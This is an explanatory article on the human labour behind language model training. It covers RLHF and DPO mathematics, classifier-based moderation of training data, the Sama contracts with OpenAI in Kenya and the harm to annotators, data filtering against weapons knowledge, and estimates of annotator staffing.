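# Human labour in training language models: data moderation, feedback staffing, annotator diversity and repeated training runs

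## Where people come into the training of a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. It can write at any length by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers train the model to do this rather than programming the ability by hand. They run it on a great many examples and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit those examples.

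Most training examples are text that people wrote for their own reasons and put on the web. A smaller part comes from people the developer pays, directly or through a contractor, to mark harmful passages, write sample answers or judge a model's answers. Companies and researchers call these workers labelers, raters, taskers, data workers or, most generally, *annotators*.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. *Post-training* is everything afterwards that turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Its best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the developer fits a second model to human judgements so that it can score answers, then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, set the pattern, and *Training language models to follow instructions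 with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training in some detail. Developers have added a great deal to this recipe in the four years since, but it is still the one to learn first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as the foundation of the modern method, and notes that the developers of the most complex later models have not released full details of their recipes.

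### Pretraining on a filtered corpus

Pretraining needs no annotators for its main task, because the correct prediction is whatever came next in the document. But a corpus gathered from the web contains abuse, pornography and incitement, and a model that learns to predict such text can also produce it. The corpus is too large for people to read in full, so where a developer uses human labels at this stage, annotators read a sample of passages and mark the harmful ones. The developer then trains a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) on their marks and uses it to screen the rest. This is one form of *data moderation*, the removal or marking of unwanted material in training data.

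Pretraining produces a *base model*, which only continues text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because they extend the pattern.

### Written examples

The next stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, teaches the model the question-and-answer format. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of prompts, each followed by a good answer, and only the answer tokens count towards training.

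For InstructGPT, annotators wrote those answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, and the dataset for this stage had about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also wrote some of the prompts, because the team needed instructions to start from and customers seldom typed them into the plain GPT-3. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks. Others gave an instruction with several example pairs of query and response, or were based on a use that a customer had named when applying for access. When answering prompts from customers, annotators had to guess what the customer wanted, and they skipped a prompt if the task was too unclear.

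Soon after the release of ChatGPT, according to Lambert, as few as 10,000 human-written examples could make up a state-of-the-art dataset. Large sets of model-written examples now work best on most tasks.

### Comparisons and the reward model

The next kind of data is the *comparison*, one annotator's judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Making this judgement is far easier than writing a good answer, which is slow. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, gives this as a core reason why comparisons work so well. The model can learn from a comparison even if both answers are wrong.

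Many interfaces for collecting human preferences show two answers and a scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, often with five points. If the scale has an even number of points, such as eight, annotators can't record a tie. Training commonly keeps only which answer was preferred and discards the strength of the preference.

Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. Those 36 are less informative than 36 separate judgements because they all come from one person looking at one prompt. When the team shuffled the comparisons into the dataset as if they were independent, the model trained on them overfitted in a single pass, learning those particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. Keeping all the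 comparisons from one prompt together in a single training step prevented this. A figure for the size of such a dataset therefore means little unless one knows whether it counts prompts, rankings or comparisons; the figure of 33,000 for InstructGPT counts prompts.

However one counts, the judgements cover a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give. To extend them, the developer trains a *reward model*, usually a language model with an altered last layer, so that it outputs a single number for any prompt and answer. The number is meant as a prediction of human preference. But annotators supply choices, not numbers, and something has to connect the two. The usual link is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that an annotator's choice is a noisy reflection of the difference in strength. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer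 $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the scores predicted what the annotator did:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen})-r(x,\text{rejected})\big).$$

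In an illustrative comparison, a prompt asks for an explanation of the tides for a ten-year-old. Answer A is short and clear, while answer B is correct but full of jargon. Partway through its training, the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the annotator prefers A. The annotator chooses A, so the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, about 0.37. If the annotator had chosen B, which the model gave a 31% chance, the loss would have been about 1.17.

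Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The push on the difference between the two scores is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave the annotator's actual choice, so an unexpected choice moves the scores more than an expected one. That factor is 0.31 if the annotator picks A, which widens the gap, and 0.69 if the annotator picks B, which narrows it.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the annotators' own written answers averaged 0. The formula also has no term for the annotator, so each answer has one score, whoever is judging. If half the annotators firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, the best fit gives both answers the same score, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart and everyone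 chose at random. A developer may also settle such disagreements before they reach the reward model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats this as a separate step in the pipeline, in which the developer combines several people's judgements of the same answers, for instance by majority rule.

### Optimising against the scores

Once the reward model is trained, it scores the assistant's answers in place of a person, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels.

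The trouble is that the scores are only as good as the comparisons behind them. An assistant that drifts far enough from its starting point will produce answers unlike any that the annotators compared, and there a high score may mean nothing. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. What they maximise, on average over prompts and answers, is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

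where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant now gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is why the literature speaks of a "KL penalty".) Suppose, again for illustration, that $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer scores 1.2. If training has made that answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.23 and the net value 0.97. If it has become a thousand times as likely, the penalty is 0.69 and the net value 0.51, so a plainer answer that scores 0.8 and is no more likely than before now counts for more. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a further reason for the penalty: it preserves variety, where the assistant might otherwise collapse onto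 a single high-scoring answer.

Their paper is better known for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the assistant without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal assistant gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score shows that $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \ln(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore replace the reward model's score with the log-ratio term and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, using the same kind of loss. In the paper's tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual method in summarisation and single-turn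 dialogue. Developers have since used it or its variants for much larger models, including Meta's Llama 3.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the need to train a separate reward model and to generate answers during training. It does not directly reduce annotation, because it still trains on comparisons between answers.

### Probing for faults and writing rubrics

People are needed again once there is a model to evaluate. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rate the quality of InstructGPT's answers from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about whether each one failed to follow the instruction, made things up, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, or gave harmful advice. They dropped an earlier question, whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. The instructions put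 helpfulness to the user first when annotators labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so an annotator could follow the instructions and still give opposite verdicts on the same answer at the two stages.

People also do *red teaming*, in which they write prompts to try to draw out dangerous, false or offensive answers from the model. The failures they find can become new training examples.

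A *rubric* is a scoring list for one prompt or one kind of prompt. Lambert gives an example for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Some of its items are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and some are looser principles, such as avoiding irrelevant detail. A person can write a rubric, but a specialised subject requires someone who knows it. In the practice Lambert describes, a language model drafts the rubric for each prompt, and people write only the instructions it follows, which cover how many items to write, what to count as essential and how heavily to weigh a common mistake.

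### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need people to judge which answer is better, because a program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution or run code against tests, and the result can serve as the reward. Training on such results is older than its current name, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which comes from Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published in the autumn of 2024. Tülu 3 used the method as a small last step, on about 10,000 prompts, after training on roughly a million written examples (most of them written by models) and a million preference pairs. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on it much more for its reasoning model R1, in January 2025, and much of post-training has since moved the same way. Many of these runs also drop the drift penalty, because it is harder for a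 bad answer to earn this kind of reward.

Human comparisons are therefore one input among several. R1's training still ended with a stage that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences, because no program can check whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other models. He adds that people now also write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

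### Three claims about this work

Three claims about the labour need stating separately, because evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

The work takes a large workforce because there are too many passages to mark, answers to write and comparisons to make for a small team, however good. Lambert puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, which suggests many hours of work but doesn't show how many people did it.

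Some also say that the workforce must be diverse. A reward model learns its scores from a *cohort*, the set of annotators whose judgements go into one dataset, so a narrow cohort should produce a narrow assistant. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their own model followed "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers. Whether that is a defect depends on what the judgements are for, which Coyne complains that developers rarely state.

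Another claim is that a developer needs several training runs to get the result right. A *training run* is one execution of a training stage from start to finish, whether or not anybody uses the resulting model. On this view, the developer has to collect judgements, train, collect fresh judgements on the new model's answers and train again, paying for annotators and computing each time. The InstructGPT paper noted that developers could alternate indefinitely between collecting comparisons and optimising against them. According to Lambert, leading models were going through many such rounds by 2026.

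## Moderating training data

Developers moderate training data before the model learns from it. Social media companies similarly remove posts that break their rules, but a mistake about one post there harms its author or readers. A single document in a training corpus hardly matters, and developers care about the combined effect of millions of decisions on what the model learns. Moderating data also differs from judging a model's answers, because annotators classify passages by the kind of text they contain rather than ranking them by quality. Strangers usually wrote these passages for some other purpose.

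The jobs overlap in practice. One outsourcing company may do all of them, and a developer may use the same classifier to clean a corpus and to check a finished model's answers. Press reports about "moderating AI content" often don't distinguish between them.

### Too much text to read

Suppose a corpus has 15 trillion tokens and a token is 0.75 words on average, which makes 11.25 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, one reading takes 45 billion minutes, or 750 million hours. A *full-time equivalent* is the hours of one person working full time for a year, here 2,000, so the reading would take

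$$\frac{15\times 10^{12}\times 0.75}{250\times 60\times 2{,}000} = 375{,}000 \text{ full-time equivalents.}$$

That allows for no second reader and no time to think about a hard case.

Older corpora were smaller, but still far too large for people to read in full. Perrigo (2023) wrote in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that a team of hundreds would have needed decades to read GPT-3's training text, which ran to hundreds of billions of words. At the same reading speed, 300 billion words would take 10,000 people working full-time for a year, or a team of 300 working for 33 years, which supports that estimate. The number of people a developer needs therefore depends on how much text they must read to train a classifier that can handle the rest.

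### From a sample to the whole corpus

OpenAI has described this process twice, once for text and once for images. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built the classifier behind its moderation service. That classifier screened customers' traffic rather than a corpus, but the steps are much the same. The paper also notes that such classifiers can filter datasets.

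Moderating training data starts with written categories. Markov and colleagues used five (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), with subcategories for the worst cases and exemptions for content such as sex education or hateful remarks quoted for discussion. When the instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels made it harder to train the model. The team met regularly to discuss passages on which the outside annotators and its own auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions with more examples.

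The next step is to assemble a seed set. For the image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. Markov and colleagues found hardly any public data on self-harm, so they had GPT-3 generate passages from templates and then labelled the passages.

A classifier trained on a seed set is poor, and labelling more text at random improves it slowly. Only 0.017% of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled contained hateful threats, so an annotator would have to read nearly 6,000 prompts on average to find one. The researchers used *active learning*, in which people label new samples chosen partly by the current classifier's scores. The classifier scored a large pool of text, and annotators received a mixture of random samples, samples with scores that indicated probable harm, and samples with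 the most uncertain scores. In a test with three rounds of about 2,000 new samples each, roughly 40% of the samples chosen this way had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of random samples.

In tests by Markov and colleagues, adding human-labelled samples of real traffic improved the classifier more than adding synthetic examples did. The team tested it on real traffic, using a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Trained on about 90,000 examples from public sources, the classifier scored 0.06 on self-harm. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the score to 0.09, and then adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.62. For hateful content, the scores at the same steps were 0.42, 0.55 and 0.84. The classifier got worse when the team added a much larger quantity of model-written examples without checking their labels.

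Random samples were poorly suited to auditing annotators. About 97% of randomly sampled traffic was harmless, so an annotator who marked everything harmless would have agreed with the auditors about 97% of the time. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten samples that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model rated above 50%, which exposed both false alarms and missed cases. The team also trained two models on separate halves of the data and used each to check the labels in the other half. Auditors reviewed a portion of the samples where model and label disagreed, and if more than 30% of that portion were labelling errors, annotators went through all the disagreements again.

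### Setting the threshold

The finished classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes everything above a cut-off. *Recall* is the share of harmful documents that the filter catches, and *precision* is the share of removed documents that really are harmful. If $p$ is the share of documents that are harmful, $d$ the recall and $f$ the share of harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake, then

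$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose a filter screens a million documents, of which 1% are harmful, with 95% recall, and wrongly removes 2% of the harmless ones. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful documents but also removes 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of removed documents that are harmful, is only 32%. Precision is low even though the filter is quite accurate, because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. If only 0.1% of the documents were harmful, precision would fall to 4.5%.

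A higher cut-off raises precision but lowers recall. If it reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.2% and recall to 70%, precision would rise to 78%, but 3,000 harmful documents would stay in the corpus instead of 500.

Precision is also low in practice. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 update*, its systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. Reviewers checked these images because a confirmed violation led to the user losing their account. For the training data, OpenAI prioritized recall because it could always teach the model more later but would find it much harder to make the model forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

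OpenAI's filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images sexualised women more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data already generated more images of men than of women, and the model trained on filtered data generated images of men almost exclusively.

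OpenAI corrected this by giving the remaining images different weights in training. If a filter removes 75% of the dog photographs and 50% of the cat photographs, counting each remaining dog photograph twice restores the balance. To do this without naming the categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. An image that the classifier rated four times as likely to come from the unfiltered data received a weight of 4. This reduced the changes for both words to about 1%. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that less selective filters for the next version enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

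### The contracts with Sama

Perrigo gives an unusually close account of the people who label text for such a classifier. He reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four employees of Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that labels data in Kenya, Uganda and India. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers contributed to a detector later built into ChatGPT, and that their labels also helped remove toxic material from training data.

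Around three dozen people worked in three groups, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Three of them told Perrigo that they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama said the number was 70. The workers' figures leave two to four minutes for each passage, which could run from 100 words to well over 1,000.

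OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. According to Perrigo, most of the workers earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior workers who checked their labels earned up to $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and the pay of quality analysts and team leaders. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52.

The price allows an estimate of the labour. The contracts ended early, and OpenAI put their final value at about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour that buys 12,000 hours, or six full-time equivalents. (At 70 passages a shift, 12,000 hours would cover some 93,000 passages, and at 150 it would cover 200,000. Since OpenAI sent tens of thousands, this looks better for Sama's figure than for the workers', but more than one person may have labelled each passage, so it doesn't settle the matter.)

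Sama and its employees gave different reasons for the end of the work. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them, some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began, and that it then stopped the pilot and gave notice that it would end its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI said that it had never wanted images in those categories, blamed a miscommunication, and said that it had not opened them. Employees said their managers had attributed the decision to a TIME investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. TIME published the investigation on 14 February, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. Both reasons may have contributed. Sama delivered its last labels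 in March, eight months early. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects, and some lost their jobs.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Two studies from August 2025 targeted dangerous knowledge rather than abuse, and needed much less new human labelling. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether a model that never reads about certain biology topics stays ignorant of them even when somebody later tries to teach it. This matters for models whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The researchers used the topics of WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test written by subject experts, as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge.

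Their filter first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers on the unwanted topics. Documents with two or more of those terms went on to a small classifier, and the other 92% or so of the 410 million pretraining documents passed without further checks. On test documents, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, depending on the test set. More than a third of the documents in those sets were unwanted, and the list's precision would be lower where such documents are rarer. The team set the classifier's cut-off very low, at a score of about 0.01, and so accepted many false alarms.

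The researchers trained the classifier on 198,184 documents. About 74,000 were research papers from collections that the WMDP team had already assembled. Language models supplied the rest by rewriting papers as lectures, articles and exams, and by labelling ordinary web pages. The whole filter took 0.83% of the computation used to train the model, and around two thirds of that went on the rewriting and labelling. The expert collections also relied on paid human work. The WMDP team spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, more than the Sama contracts were worth.

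O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. On the WMDP-Bio questions that a model can't solve by guessing from the answer choices, the unfiltered model got 43.2% right and two filtered versions got 34.7% and 33.9%. Random guessing would get 25%. The filtered models showed no clear loss on unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on the material the filter had removed, more than ten times what the best safeguards applied after pretraining could withstand. They could still answer when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection if a model can search the web.

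In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested six kinds of classifier. They had no labelled test documents, so they made some from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to WMDP questions and to harmless science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much. They instead used a much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, that did almost as well. At their preferred cut-off, filtering lowered the trained language model's accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing, with no significant loss elsewhere.

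One result from Chen and colleagues suggests a risk in doing without human labels. They also tried a filter that removed a document only if both the small model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged it. Sonnet had scored highest on the synthetic test documents, but the filter slightly raised the trained model's knowledge of weapons instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. For human checking, they describe a manual review of flagged samples, which did match what they meant to remove.

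A newer variant removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this by trying to suppress medical knowledge. For models of 1.8 billion parameters, it reports a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that training became 7,000 times less efficient at teaching medicine. The effect grew with model size.

These results should not be assumed to apply to the Sama project. Facts about virology come from a small set of documents, most of which a filter can remove, but a model needs little precise knowledge to be abusive. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge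 but not for tendencies, though they call this speculation. If they are right, labels like those from Kenya may be more useful for screening a model's answers than for filtering its training data.

### The harm to the people who read

All four Sama employees whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They described counselling sessions as unhelpful, and as rare because the pressure to label more left little time for them. Sama disputed part of this and said that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content was limited.

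The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* collects similar, more recent accounts from several news organisations. Annotators in India, at least half of them women, watch about 800 videos a day, which would be one every 36 seconds in an eight-hour day. Many of the videos show pornography, assault or child abuse. The accounts mention broken sleep, damaged relationships and a protective emotional numbness. Many annotators work from home under strict non-disclosure agreements, so they often can't tell their families what they have seen. Scry AI, a company, estimates that India's small towns and villages have at least 200,000 annotators, but that figure includes all kinds of data labelling.

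These testimonies, collected by journalists, can't show how common the harm is. Four people from a team of three dozen chose to talk, and those who suffered most may be the most likely to do so. Some of the Indian workers also seem to have moderated social media feeds rather than training data, though the material is much the same in both jobs. Sama paid its workers a monthly bonus of about $70 for the explicit content, which suggests that it didn't consider this ordinary office work.

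The litigation in Kenya concerns social media. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* reports that after Perrigo's investigation of Sama's Facebook work, and as a result of it, Facebook was sued and the workers voted to form a union. The lawsuit was still in progress at the time of writing. A ruling on what Facebook owes its moderators would be the obvious comparison for what an AI developer owes the people who label its training data, but it would not directly decide that question.

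### The work that classifiers leave

Data moderation mostly doesn't require a large workforce. Reading a modern corpus would take hundreds of thousands of people a year, but OpenAI's contracts with Sama bought only about six full-time equivalents. Markov and colleagues' paper used a larger set of labels, but labelling all 150,000 of its public and real-traffic examples once, at 70 to 250 a shift, would have taken only three to ten full-time equivalents. Even a second check of suspicious documents is better suited to a machine. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about 34.5 million documents, which nearly 780 people would need a year to review at 200 a shift, whereas the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. A developer that covers many languages will need more labels than these projects did, since only about 5% of Markov and colleagues' examples were not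 in English, but the total would still be tiny compared with the corpus.

Deciding what belongs in a category is harder to automate, and people have to keep doing it as new cases come up. One Sama employee read a story in which a character's consent became ambiguous halfway through, and asked OpenAI whether to mark it as sexual violence. The documents that Perrigo saw contain no answer. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by using an existing test to define unwanted knowledge, which they acknowledge was a shortcut.

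People also have to catch the classifier's mistakes, and sending them only the cases where its confidence is low may miss some of the worst mistakes. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, had four language models label posts and comments that several people had already rated for such things as hate speech and violence. The models were less certain where the people disagreed, which supports the usual practice of sending people the uncertain cases. But when a model chose a label that no person had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. The largest had only 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for today's best models. It suggests that auditors should also check cases where the classifier is confident, as Markov and colleagues did with their random samples.

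Active learning greatly cut how much Markov and colleagues' annotators had to read, but it raised the share of undesired text in what they did read from 3.4% to about 40%. A developer can limit this exposure to some extent. To reduce false alarms in its DALL-E 2 filters, OpenAI set the cut-off so low that most of the flagged images its labellers saw were harmless. That method doesn't find what a filter misses, so OpenAI also searched for images similar to the violent and sexual ones its classifier had overlooked, and a person had to look at each of them.

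## How many people feedback takes

In data moderation, the corpus sets the size of the job and a classifier does most of the reading. With feedback, the developer decides how many judgements to buy, and the labour follows from that decision:

$$\text{hours} = \frac{N\,a\,m}{60}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of items (such as pairs of answers), $a$ is the number of annotators who judge each item, and $m$ is the number of minutes each judgement takes. Dividing the hours by 2,000 gives full-time equivalents.

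Collecting 1.4 million comparisons, with one annotator for each and five minutes per judgement, would take about 117,000 hours, or 58 people working full time for a year. At $15 an hour, wages would come to $1.75 million. Finishing in three months would take about 233 people, each working about 500 hours. If three annotators judged each pair, the hours, wages and staffing would triple, requiring 175 people for a year or 700 for three months.

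The wage and the five minutes are illustrative, but the volume is real. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its model of that name, reports 1,418,091 comparisons. Five minutes each seems reasonable, because the average example, including earlier dialogue, had about 800 tokens, which takes 2.4 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the annotators also wrote the prompts. Simpler pairs would need less time. Annotators for the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair.

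### Training, review and discarded work

A more realistic formula has three more terms:

$$\text{hours} = \frac{N\,a\,m}{60}\cdot\frac{1+v}{s} + P\,t,$$

where $v$ is the time spent on review as a fraction of the time spent judging, $s$ is the share of judgements that the developer keeps, $P$ is the number of annotators and $t$ is the hours of training each one needs. With 10% for review, 80% of judgements kept and ten hours of training each (again illustrative), 1.4 million usable comparisons take about 164,000 hours. That is 82 full-time equivalents instead of 58, and 327 people instead of 233 if the work has to finish in three months.

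The share kept can be much lower than 80%. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), 41 crowdworkers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers paid all of them but had to disregard the answers of 23, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Other developers discard work deliberately. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia for which three to five annotators judged each pair. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed too much. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant dataset that omits every comparison in which the annotator chose the weakest available preference. In both cases, annotators made more judgements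 than the published total suggests.

The amount of review varies even more. Each annotation in *HelpSteer* (2023), Nvidia's first dataset in this series, went through at least two human reviews, so reviewers may have spent as long on it as the annotator did. *MM-RLHF* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, reports 8 experts supporting just over 50 annotators, who redid low-quality samples. Bai and colleagues did hardly any formal review. They tried having annotators check each other's conversations, but those who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the choices were harder. The team instead judged annotators by spot-checking their writing.

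Training, unlike the other terms, depends on the number of people. Meta gave its candidates four tests: a 50-minute language test, 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking, 31 questions that involved grading answers, and a writing test of at least six responses. Ten hours of this adds relatively little time for someone who then works for months. HelpSteer3 had over 6,400 annotators for 40,476 pairs, which at three to five judgements a pair is only 19 to 32 judgements each. At ten minutes a judgement, each person would work for between three and a little over five hours, and even two hours of training would add about 40% to 60% to that time.

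Each judgement can also take longer as a project goes on. The average example in Llama 2's feedback data grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, partly because Meta asked for longer conversations. As the model improved, annotators marked more pairs as nearly equal or too close to judge. A developer that discards such pairs, as Anthropic did, would have to pay for more judgements to get the same number of usable ones.

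### Four counts of the same workforce

Published figures for the number of annotators range from fewer than 20 to hundreds of thousands. Much of that spread comes from counting different things.

A vendor might have 100,000 people registered on its platform, of whom 10,000 do some work in a given week. One developer's project might use 1,000 of those for five hours a week each, which comes to 5,000 hours a week, the equivalent of 125 full-time workers. A journalist could truthfully report the size of the workforce as 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 or 125, although the largest figure is 800 times the smallest.

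The registered total counts everyone a vendor might call on, including people who signed up once and never returned. The weekly figure is closer to the number of people who earn something from the work. The project figure matters for diversity because it counts the people whose judgements went into one dataset. Only full-time equivalents measure how much labour the developer used.

A project's headcount may include everyone who ever took part or only those working at one time. The first count grows with turnover even if the amount of work stays the same.

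InstructGPT's figure of 40 contractors covers one project, so it can't be compared with the estimate of at least 200,000 annotators in small-town and rural India, which isn't limited to a single project.

### InstructGPT's 40 contractors

Ouyang and colleagues found their contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They wanted people who would notice harmful text and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Candidates therefore flagged passages that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. The researchers also marked candidates' own written answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. Each candidate then named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers asked this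 last question in place of demographic selection, which they said they could not legally use in hiring contractors.

The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for writing, but the final choice was subjective. Those who passed received training, detailed written instructions and access to a shared chat room where they could ask the researchers questions.

Annotators ranked answers to 51,094 prompts: 33,207 for training the reward model and 17,887 for checking it. The usual figure of 33,000 covers only the training prompts. Each prompt had four to nine answers, so the training prompts alone produced between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons, less any ties. The dataset also included 14,378 prompts with written answers, though the team made some of these by reusing an instruction with different examples.

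Assuming, for illustration, 15 minutes per ranking and 10 per written answer (most answers were very short), the whole collection took about 15,200 hours, or 7.6 full-time equivalents. Forty people working full-time could do that in less than ten weeks. The estimate leaves out training and the final evaluations, but even double that would be well below 40 full-time equivalents.

The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, from the same suppliers but given no screening test, judged the finished models and agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so screening does not seem to have been necessary for agreement. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarisation, a narrower task, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

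Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35, and men and women were nearly equal in number. All but two had a degree, and seven had a master's. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, with four people each (22%), followed by American, with three (17%). Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian, but this may include some of the Bangladeshis, because the published list has no South Asian category. Fewer than half the contractors replied, and nothing is known about how the others differed.

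### Volumes and headcounts elsewhere

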